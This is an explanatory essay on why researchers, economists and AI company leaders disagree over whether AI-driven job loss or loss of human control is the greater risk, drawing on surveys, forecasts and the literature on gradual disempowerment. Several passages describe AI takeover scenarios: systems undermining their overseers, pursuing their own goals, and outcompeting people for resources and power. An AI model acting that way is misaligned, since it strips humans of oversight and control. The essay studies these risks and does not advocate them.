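# Job Loss or Loss of Control: Why People Who Study AI Disagree About Its Main Risks, and How the Disagreement Affects Policy

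## Two worries about AI and the people who hold them

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, describing superhuman AI as a threat to "the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*).

Some people fear mainly that AI will do human work more cheaply than humans can, and that many workers will lose their jobs or much of their pay. Others fear mainly that companies will build AI systems nobody can control, and that humanity will die out or permanently lose its say over its future. Many economists and much of the public treat unemployment as the main danger and have often regarded extinction as science fiction. Some of the researchers who study AI catastrophes accept that mass unemployment would be painful but consider extinction or loss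 of control the greater danger. Legislators and funders can attend to only so much, so the disagreement affects which research gets money and which bills get written.

### The main terms

*Economic displacement* means that workers lose jobs, pay or bargaining power because AI does their work more cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that began with a 2023 summit of governments, cites a study of one online marketplace for freelancers. Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, writing jobs there had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

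An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly this meaning in *Existential Risks*. He excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade because humanity could eventually recover from them, horrible as they would be. A decade of mass unemployment doesn't qualify either, unless it leads to something that people cannot reverse. An outcome that everybody survives can qualify if the loss of humanity's prospects is severe and permanent.

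*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. It could lead to an existential catastrophe, but such a catastrophe could also happen without it. For example, someone could use a perfectly obedient system to design a plague. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an active form, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. The passive form is hard to separate from displacement, because work is one of the things people would hand over to AI.

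*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims people intend it to have. Training does not guarantee this. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Alignment does not protect jobs, because an employer may want to cut its payroll, and an aligned system could help it do so.

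*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also counts systems that only match the highest human performance in important areas, and says there is no rigorous scientific guarantee that such systems would stay controllable. *Transformative AI* is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, writing in 2016 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used the term for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or greater. He wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" because AI might change the world that much without outdoing humans at everything. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, wrote that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

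### Who holds which worry

AI risk researchers study how advanced AI could cause catastrophe. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed a prominent researcher, the head of the Alignment Research Center, who said the chance of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

AI researchers as a whole hold a wide range of views. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology"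 and expect its large effects to take decades, in an essay quoted in Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026).

Economists disagree even about jobs, the subject on which outsiders most often defer to them. *We Must Act Now* (beSpacific, 2026) cites a 2026 Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, in which half expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. Sixteen people are too few to represent the profession, but their answers varied enough to cast doubt on claims about "what economists think".

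The staff of AI companies are no more united. In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) contrasted public remarks by Altman and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah spoke of "a real possibility" that AI will displace human labour on a very large scale, while Altman thought a jobs apocalypse unlikely and admitted that his earlier projections had been wrong. The two companies may differ less than this suggests. A day earlier, Rogelberg's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (2026) had reported that Anthropic's chief executive was also softening his forecasts, as both companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Company leaders change their forecasts about jobs within months, and they have a commercial interest in what they predict.

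Another group studies harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and misinformation. Some of its members doubt the premise of very powerful AI. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, for example, titled their book *The AI Con*. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) notes that critics who favour "responsible development" have called the focus on existential risk a diversion from more imminent problems. Those critics count disruption of the labour market among these problems, so on this point they agree with the economists who worry about jobs.

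The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* describes jobs as one of the most pressing concerns about AI for politicians and the public.

These groups overlap, and a person's group is a rather weak guide to what they believe. Christiano, the risk researcher who fears a takeover, recently joined OpenAI's board. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement on AI and the economy that Fortune (2026) covered in July. Hinton, Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts very optimistic forecasts of AI's productivity benefits, were senior advisers to Bengio's report, and Kapoor was in its writing group.

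### Four questions that people argue as one

What does help is knowing which question the person is answering. There are at least four:

- How capable will AI become, and when?
- What does capable AI do to the economy?
- Does it stay under human control?
- Which harm deserves scarce attention?

AI capabilities have advanced a long way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in November 2026. AI has still not automated white-collar work as a whole. Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that this is partly because the models lack basic learning abilities.

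The open dispute is over how fast AI will improve. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself very fast with a fixed stock of computer chips. Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is too weak.

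The economic question depends only partly on how capable AI becomes. Tawil sorts opinion into three camps: the alarmed, who expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade; the patient, who expect slow change over several decades; and the excited, who expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. The camps disagree about how fast AI will improve and how readily firms will adopt it, and also about how much new work will appear and how soon. Someone who expects AI to become extremely capable can therefore still expect employment to hold steady.

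In February 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman told an audience in New Delhi that superintelligence could soon outdo the world's most powerful executives (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*). A month earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that AI "more capable than everyone" might arrive in one to two years, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He also predicted in the essay that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. By May, Altman was "delighted" that fewer of these jobs had disappeared than expected.

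Whether people lose control of AI depends on more than its capabilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control requires that AI systems be able to undermine human control, that they tend to do so, and that people deploy them where they can do harm. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about the second condition. They differ on how well future AIs will treat people and on how much it counts that current ones mostly seem nice.

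People who agreed on all this could still disagree about which harm should come first. The answer depends on how they weigh a likely, moderate harm against a less likely but far larger one, and on how much an extra million dollars or an extra law could do to reduce each. Someone might think loss of control is the graver danger but still work on unemployment, because governments know how to run retraining schemes, whereas aligning a superintelligence is still an unsolved problem.

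Suppose that Ana and Ben both expect AI to beat the best humans at every kind of desk work by 2030. Ana thinks that falling prices will create demand for new kinds of human work, that developers will keep their systems obedient, and that public money should go to helping workers through the change. Ben thinks that wages will collapse, that people will lose control of the systems, and that the money should go to alignment. Ben is much more pessimistic about jobs than Ana, but someone who knew only their spending priorities would guess the opposite, because Ana would spend more on helping workers.

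How much of the real quarrel is about forecasts, and how much about values? Koçak and colleagues tried to measure it. They took what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long interview show, had said about AI, used language models to break each argument into its premises, and paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic. Within each pair they looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers resolved the others. The average shares for the two topics that matter here were:

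| What the root disagreement was about | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

So the speakers mostly disagreed about what will happen and why, though individual pairs can also disagree about values. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they differ over whether the gains will spread and whether the damage will correct itself. They also differ over whether a change that is good on average justifies urgent action, which is a question of values.

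These figures warrant caution because guests on one podcast don't represent any particular group, and because the language models had to infer the 42.5% of value premises that speakers left unstated. The bigger limitation is that each pair covers only one topic. People who fear for jobs are paired with people who do not, and people who fear for human survival with people who do not, but no one who puts jobs first is paired with someone who puts survival first. Values could easily matter more in that disagreement, and these figures cannot rule that out.

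### Framing, salience and the fringe

*Framing* is the choice of what a problem is said to be about, and it affects which answers seem relevant. If the problem with AI is job loss, then wage insurance and training programmes, both of which Tawil recommends piloting, are sensible responses. They don't address loss of control, where the discussion is about testing AI systems and limiting what they have permission to do. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, has criticised companies for pursuing "smarter-than-human AI that is designed to replace people". A listener could take "replace" to mean taking people's jobs or taking the place of humanity altogether, so the phrase fits both frames. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes public debate about AI as a competition between different pictures of what the technology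 is, and argues that disagreement among experts adds to the public's mixed feelings.

*Salience*, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important, differs from agreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 national poll of US voters in which 70% agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction. Respondents could agree with it without putting extinction ahead of jobs or rent.

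Even among specialists, the risks that worry people most are not always the ones rated most severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of AI risk that worried them most over the five years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8% of them picked. Over-reliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among these worries but twentieth when experts in each area rated severity. One possible explanation in the study is that some risks are more salient to people who do not specialise in them. Another is that the severity scale missed something the experts cared about.

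In policy, a *fringe* question is one that respected bodies decline to study, fund or ask about, whether or not the fear behind it is sound. The label can change. In 2016, Karnofsky announced that one funder, Open Philanthropy, would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. By 2026, more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated advisers to Bengio's report, which had one section on loss of control and another on the labour market.

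The same report also shows topics moving the other way, though nobody called them unimportant. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left those subjects to others, including a United Nations panel. This division of labour doesn't make a subject fringe as long as someone else covers it. If nobody does, the omission can look like evidence that the subject is fringe. For example, if a survey of economists has no question about extinction, it will find no economists who worry about it, and a reader can easily conclude that economists aren't worried.

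## Why some AI risk researchers rank mass unemployment below loss of control

The website of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has a menu of the world's most pressing problems that does not include mass unemployment. Loss of control comes first among the "core problems", which also include climate change and factory farming. The "emerging priorities" include gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them.

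AISafety.info, a volunteer-run website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, once ranked unemployment below loss of control. Its answer *Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?* called unemployment a real concern, but focused on the fear that a superintelligence able to outcompete many people for jobs "might also be able to kill us all". A later version, *What about technological unemployment from AI?*, no longer ranks the two risks.

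People have argued about this ranking since at least 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI risk researchers post, and on related blogs. Those who worry less about jobs have several reasons, some stronger than others.

### How much worse extinction would be

The simplest reason is the size of the harm. A country can recover from mass unemployment but not from extinction, which these researchers think loss of control could cause. One LessWrong commenter argued that survival comes first because people have to be alive to worry about unemployment.

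Extinction would be a larger harm than mass unemployment, but that doesn't settle the ranking, because it may also be much less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that 1.6 billion workers lose 30% of their well-being for 10 years. The expected loss is 0.6 × 1.6 billion × 0.3 × 10, or 2.88 billion years of well-being. Extinction would take about 40 remaining years from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion years. The two expected losses are equal when the probability of extinction is 2.88 ÷ 320, or 0.9%.

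A reader who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median answer AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, gets an expected loss of 16 billion years, more than five times the loss from displacement. A reader who puts it at 0.1% gets 0.32 billion years, about a ninth of the loss from displacement. The two rank the risks in opposite orders, though they may share the same concern for workers and for survival.

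The break-even point moves a lot with the assumptions:

| What the sum assumes | Expected loss from displacement (billion years) | Loss if extinction happens (billion years) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.88 | 320 | 0.9% |
| Displacement lasts 40 years | 11.52 | 320 | 3.6% |
| 100 billion future people, with 70 years each, also count | 2.88 | 7,320 | 0.04% |

If future generations count, even the reader at 0.1% should rank extinction first. Philosophers disagree about whether to count them this way, since someone who never exists may not have lost anything. A reader who wouldn't count them will still use the first row.

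The calculation leaves out deaths caused by job loss, harm to workers' families, and any benefit from cheaper goods. It leaves out the possibility that humanity survives but permanently loses control over its future. It also assumes the two risks are independent, which some participants in the debate deny.

The comparison's most practical omission is how much anyone can reduce either risk. Suppose a budget could cut the loss from displacement by a tenth or the probability of extinction by a hundredth. For a reader who puts the probability of extinction at 5%, the money would save 0.29 billion years if spent on displacement and 0.16 billion if spent on extinction. That reader could consistently consider extinction the greater risk and still spend the money on helping workers.

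### Whether displacement would be brief

Some researchers are also less alarmed by mass unemployment because they think it may not have time to happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued this in an imaginary dialogue, *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013).

He began with textbook economics. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so that 30 units produce 10 hot dogs in buns. If automation halves the labour in a hot dog, some workers move to making buns and the economy produces 15 of each. Something like this happened when the share of the population working in farming fell from 95% to 2% without leaving everyone else unemployed.

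AI could break the pattern only if it could do nearly all human work. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI this capable would improve its own code and become superhuman before firms had time to adopt its weaker predecessors. He wrote that asking how superintelligence would affect the labour market was like asking how the Moon crashing into the Earth would affect trade between the US and China.

Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI* by asking how good AI must be to leave people permanently without work. If AI replaced America's three million truck drivers, Karnofsky wrote, they would find other jobs. To keep them out of work, AI and robots would have to beat them at essentially every task anyone would pay for, including caring for people and delicate manual work. An AI that could do the work of successful scientists and engineers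 might need neither skill. So AI could threaten humanity before it makes anyone unemployable.

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was then moving from Google to Anthropic, put the two in the more familiar order. He thought mass unemployment would take models quite a bit better than those of early 2025, and catastrophe would take models much better still. Part of his disagreement with Karnofsky is over what counts as mass unemployment. Karnofsky had in mind people with no skill left to sell and set temporary displacement aside, whereas Carlini was thinking of employers who no longer need the staff they have. A 55-year-old translator who ends up stacking shelves would count as job loss for Carlini but not for Karnofsky.

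Recent forecasts seem to support the brevity argument. In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. In the same month everyone who wrote a forecast from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. If these forecasts are right, mass displacement of workers would last only a few years before something far larger happened.

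But the length of the gap between mass job loss and superhuman AI is what matters, and an early date for superhuman AI doesn't determine that length. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. On a path like that, AI could be good enough to displace a great many workers for a decade or more before it can do everything.

The gap could also be short because employment, according to *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts*, may respond very unevenly to automation. While machines have only some human skills, people move into work that needs the others, and employment holds. Once little of that work is left, employment could fall quickly. Steady employment figures today would then be weak evidence about the next few years, and governments would get little warning.

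Yudkowsky's forecast has a mixed record. He did not expect programmers to improve broad AI gradually through the range of human ability, but companies have since spent years doing roughly that. He had conceded that such progress could eventually push wages down, so one of his reasons for dismissing the risk to jobs is now weaker. Mass unemployment has not followed so far. Bengio and colleagues cite new research from the US and Denmark that found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI, or its use of AI, and overall employment.

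Even a temporary disruption can last longer than a working life. The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Yudkowsky that the machines of the Industrial Revolution got going in the 1770s or 1780s, but British workers didn't see big wage gains until the 1840s.

### Whether abundance would take care of it

Suppose that alignment works. AISafety.info suggests that once AI does most human labour, the economy may be so productive that nobody needs to work to live. A LessWrong commenter thought a superintelligence that wanted to help could very easily keep humanity in good conditions. The remaining task would be to share out the income, which people have long done with varying success.

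Other commenters object to the word "unemployment" because it covers both poverty and leisure. Retired people have no jobs, one of them pointed out, and many are doing well. Official statistics do little to separate the two. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is high in a society where everybody must work all day to avoid starving. On this view, the danger is falling income, and a fall in employment could be good.

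The distinction is sound, but a displaced worker may lack the savings or pension that a retired person has. Displaced workers would enjoy the leisure and abundance only as long as someone kept paying them.

*Alignment is not all you need* argues that most proposals for a universal basic income don't explain why the owners of AI would share their wealth. Countries that get most of their wealth from oil or minerals tend to develop poor institutions and high inequality, because their rulers don't need a productive population. AI could put every country in that position. One proposal mentioned on AISafety.info is the windfall clause, in which AI companies promise in advance to share extraordinary profits, but this only works if courts enforce the promise. Alignment doesn't give owners a reason to share either, since an AI that faithfully obeys its owner will share the proceeds only if the owner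 wants to or a government can make the owner do so.

### Whether it is somebody else's job

One LessWrong commenter argued that if AI increases total wealth, the only possible problem is bad politics, which is unrelated to the skills of people who work on AI. Economists, labour ministries and trade unions already work on employment, while relatively few people know how to work on alignment. An extra alignment researcher may therefore do more good than an extra labour economist, even if the two problems are equally serious.

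This is a decent reason for one person's choice of career but a weaker one for a whole field to leave the subject alone, because economists also limit what they study. In *The economics of transformative AI*, an economist divides the topic into the good (growth), the bad (disrupted labour markets and inequality) and the ugly (catastrophic risks and alignment), and admits to having little to say about the ugly. If economists study how displaced workers will get an income and alignment researchers study how to control AI systems, neither group has to ask whether people who no longer work could keep any power.

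### Grace's argument that the two risks are often one

Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group known for its surveys of AI researchers. In April 2026 Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, rejected the ranking altogether. The argument, which also appeared on her personal blog as *AI unemployment and AI extinction*, goes roughly like this:

1. People build AI that does everything better than they do, and turn it into agents that act independently on goals people would not have chosen.
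2. With more capable agents around that want different things, people get fewer resources and less influence.
3. Deliberate extermination is only one way for this to happen, and an unprecedented one. People normally get their way by earning wages, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics.
4. AI that outcompetes people for jobs would probably outcompete them at all of these. It is hard to imagine that nobody is worth employing but people still do well at political strategy.
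5. Mass unemployment would therefore usually be the most visible part of a general loss of power, and that loss could end in ruin.

Grace thinks that, in many cases, asking whether someone worries more about unemployment or extinction is like asking whether they wear a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying. She accepts that job loss alone would be an excruciating upheaval but probably not the end of humanity. She also accepts that either outcome could happen without the other. If AI cared about people in the right way, there could be unemployment without extinction, and a very capable AI could exterminate people who still had jobs.

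The argument depends mostly on its first step, that AI systems pursue their own goals. If they pursue their owners' goals instead, their skill at investing and persuasion benefits the owners. Everyone else may lose power, but humanity as a whole does not.

One commenter on LessWrong argued that even total unemployment would not make humanity extinct. If a single person controlled every AI doing every job and abolished all payments to everyone else, that person and their family would still have plenty of food and goods. Another commenter replied that nobody was likely to keep enough control over such capable AI to save even themselves and their friends, and that one person surviving in control would be a relatively good outcome. By then they were disagreeing about how hard alignment is rather than about unemployment.

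Another argument uses comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook ten meals. If the AI's time is limited, it does best to write reports and buy meals from the person. So being worse at everything does not by itself put people out of work. But the principle doesn't guarantee a living wage. If running another AI costs almost nothing, its owner can have it cook too, and the price of a meal may fall so low that the person can't live on what they earn from cooking.

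The defenders of trade then argued that a family that owned land could grow its own food, or have machines grow it, whatever happened to wages. One participant answered that the poorer 55% of the world's people own about 1% of its capital. Others asked who would protect the family's title to the land. If the police need AI to keep up with criminals who use AI, then ownership depends on the police's AI doing what people want. The commenter who had most firmly separated unemployment from extinction agreed that superhuman AI would probably take what it wanted without buying it, and saw that as a reason not to call the danger "unemployment".

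### Losing power without a takeover

Grace's argument depends on AI systems having their own agendas. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power even if no AI set out to take it. They also presented the argument at a leading machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the fact that these systems have never been able to run without people. Consumers account for around 70% of spending in the US economy. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, has stayed near 60% for over a century. A café sells coffee to a nurse because she has wages, and she has wages because a hospital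 needs her. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and it would have less reason to do so if its revenue came from AI companies instead.

This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose out to a competitor that doesn't. Employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for human staff but face few such costs for AI. Students and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so the replacement happens sooner. As AI companies grow richer, they can spend more on influencing the politicians and the public who might otherwise have slowed them down.

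Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while the share of the economy they direct shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. The promise of abundance doesn't reassure the researchers because even the comfortable outcome, if permanent, could count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

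Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, doubts that the loss of wages would leave all humans without power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) argues that even if wages vanish, some people will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition among many copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. He expects a few people to hold most of the power, which he considers a serious danger, but he does not expect humans as a whole to lose it. He guessed that the disempowerment of all humans despite successful alignment was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

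To someone who owns no capital, these futures may seem only slightly different. One LessWrong commenter rated a permanent "techno-feudalism" only a little better than everyone dying. The difference still affects what to work on, because the remedy for concentrated power is to constrain particular people and companies.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered the point about ownership in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that the English aristocracy owned all the land and had all the political connections, but still missed out on most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who once owned everything also became figureheads. A commenter elsewhere argued that several kings gave up their powers peacefully only after other kings had been beheaded in revolutions. On that reading, the history of kings is a better precedent for an AI takeover than for a gradual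 loss of power. Either way, it shows that people can keep a legal title after losing the power that came with it, though it is much harder to tell from a few examples how often this happens.

Davidson would also put off most work on the problem because it unfolds slowly, so people will understand it better later and can use powerful AI to deal with it. Jan Kulveit complained in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025) that alignment researchers often respond similarly, saying that either aligned AIs will solve the problem or we are doomed anyway. He conceded that it might be just another problem that better thinking can solve. But people may lose leverage while they wait, since strikes work only while somebody needs the strikers' labor.

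Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, thinks the scenario treats people as too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he points out that every feedback loop in it makes matters worse, as if nobody would organise against losing their livelihood and influence. Kulveit and colleagues asked whether people would notice and resist, and answered that economic power would also shape politics and culture. But they did not show that this would always overcome resistance. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, because people react to what they think is coming. Such conflict would make a smooth loss of control less likely, but it would not make the future safer.

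Someone can also accept the whole gradual disempowerment scenario without ranking it as the top risk. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz doubts that humans would survive it for long and knows of no good solution, but he adds that other things could go wrong earlier and faster, especially if the first attempt to align a superintelligence fails.

### The case for treating work as a safety problem

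The same conference accepted Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty's *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025). They complain that AI safety researchers concentrate on harmful content, manipulation and existential risks and neglect what AI does to people's livelihoods. They suggest that the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of "human agency and economic dignity in the workforce", and they cite Kulveit's argument that replacing labour weakens people's control over society.

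Their evidence is mostly about harms that have already begun. Job posts for writing and coding on online labour markets fell by 21% after ChatGPT was released, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators were released. In another study they cite, students who relied on GPT-4 for practice problems in mathematics did worse when they had to work alone. They also draw on the economics of saving. People normally save in good years to get through lean ones, but workers who cannot predict their earnings find this harder and tend to save more of what they earn. Their proposed remedies include support for displaced workers, royalties for people whose work trains AI systems, and better detection of AI-generated content.

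All this better supports calling job loss an immediate risk than calling it the greatest one. Hazra and colleagues do not estimate how likely or how large the other dangers are, so a reader who already puts the chance of extinction at 5% has little reason to rank job loss higher. Royalties and labels on AI-generated text would not help anyone correct or stop a system that had escaped control. The paper makes a stronger case that the field should include people who study job loss. If safety research is supposed to make AI good for people, it seems odd to leave out the effect most people expect to feel.

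A long post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum did try to compare the two risks. Its author, a software developer who had built economic models for hedge funds, argued that falling labour participation deserves as much attention in the debate on AI alignment as catastrophe and extinction, because mass unemployment would weaken governments and reduce funding for alignment research just when both were needed most. This argument should appeal even to someone who cares only about extinction, since a country in a depression would struggle to handle a dangerous AI.

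The post's estimate of deaths is less well supported. It relies on research by Harvey Brenner, who told the US Congress in 1979 that a rise of one percentage point in unemployment increases deaths by about 2%. The author projected from this that unemployment above 30% worldwide for several years could kill a hundred million people. But Brenner was studying recessions, when output falls and governments run short of money. If AI displaced workers while output grew, governments would have more money to support them, though they might not choose to spend it that way.

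The author put the chance of sustained unemployment of 20% or more within 20 years at 30% to 50%. He or she considered a catastrophe with hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths roughly ten times less likely, and extinction ten times less likely than that. These estimates imply a 0.3% to 0.5% chance of extinction, below the 0.9% break-even point in the illustration. Christiano's estimate for a single year is well above that point, although it includes takeovers that people survive.

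## Two surveys of AI researchers that asked about risk in different ways

The 5% chance of extinction in the earlier comparison of losses came from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group. People cite it to show that AI researchers take extinction seriously. Anyone who wants to show the opposite can cite a survey in which a University College London (UCL) team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of those who answered named existential risk, and about 7% named jobs.

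Both teams heard from thousands of people who publish research on AI. The teams asked quite different questions, so their differing results probably don't mean that the two groups hold opposite opinions.

### Who answered

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They kept the topic vague in the invitation so that people with strong views on risk would not be more likely than others to take part. They offered everyone $50 after a trial showed that this raised the response rate.

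O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed a broader group. They collected 165,226 names from AI papers in a public archive and wrote to a random selection. Their respondents include scientists who only apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI.

| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | October 2023 | June to July 2024 |
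| People contacted | 18,459 (working addresses) | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Answers | 2,778 | 7,595 started, 5,318 finished, 4,260 used |
| Response rate as the team reports it | 15% | 7.6% |

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, gives UCL's response rate as 4% instead of 7.6%. The 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4% counts only people who finished it and ticked the consent box, since the UCL team used only their answers. If we count everyone who finished, the rates are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. Most of the people either team contacted never replied, and they may think differently from those who did.

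### How wording changed the answers about extinction

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction. It also asked nearly all of them about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
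| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that AI advances cause such an outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that high-level machine intelligence, if built, turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. One respondent in ten put at least a 25% chance on an extremely bad outcome.

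The answers about control are inconsistent with the rest. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, because it is only one of those routes. Yet people who got the question about control gave a median twice as high. The groups probably didn't differ in their opinions, since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and found the same pattern in its 2022 survey. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. Many researchers who answered 5% might have answered 10% if they had been asked about control.

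Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts about work. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the researchers could not explain the 69-year gap. A newspaper could use the same survey to report that full automation is a generation away or nearly a century away.

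Even the format of the question affected the forecasts. Respondents asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked for its probability by fixed dates put the 50% point 34 years away.

An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues suggests that the extinction estimates could be even more fragile. They asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than the others'. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant anything so small, because someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. That is a fair point about what they meant, but they might not have stuck to 5%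 after seeing examples like the lightning one.

It is also unclear which outcomes the 5% covers. The questions asked about "severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, and AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind. Some respondents wrote in other disasters when they had the chance.

### How UCL sorted the worries

In the UCL survey, 3,718 people gave written answers to the question about their greatest worry. The team tried topic-modelling software, found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and came up with 65 categories, which the team then reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

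| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

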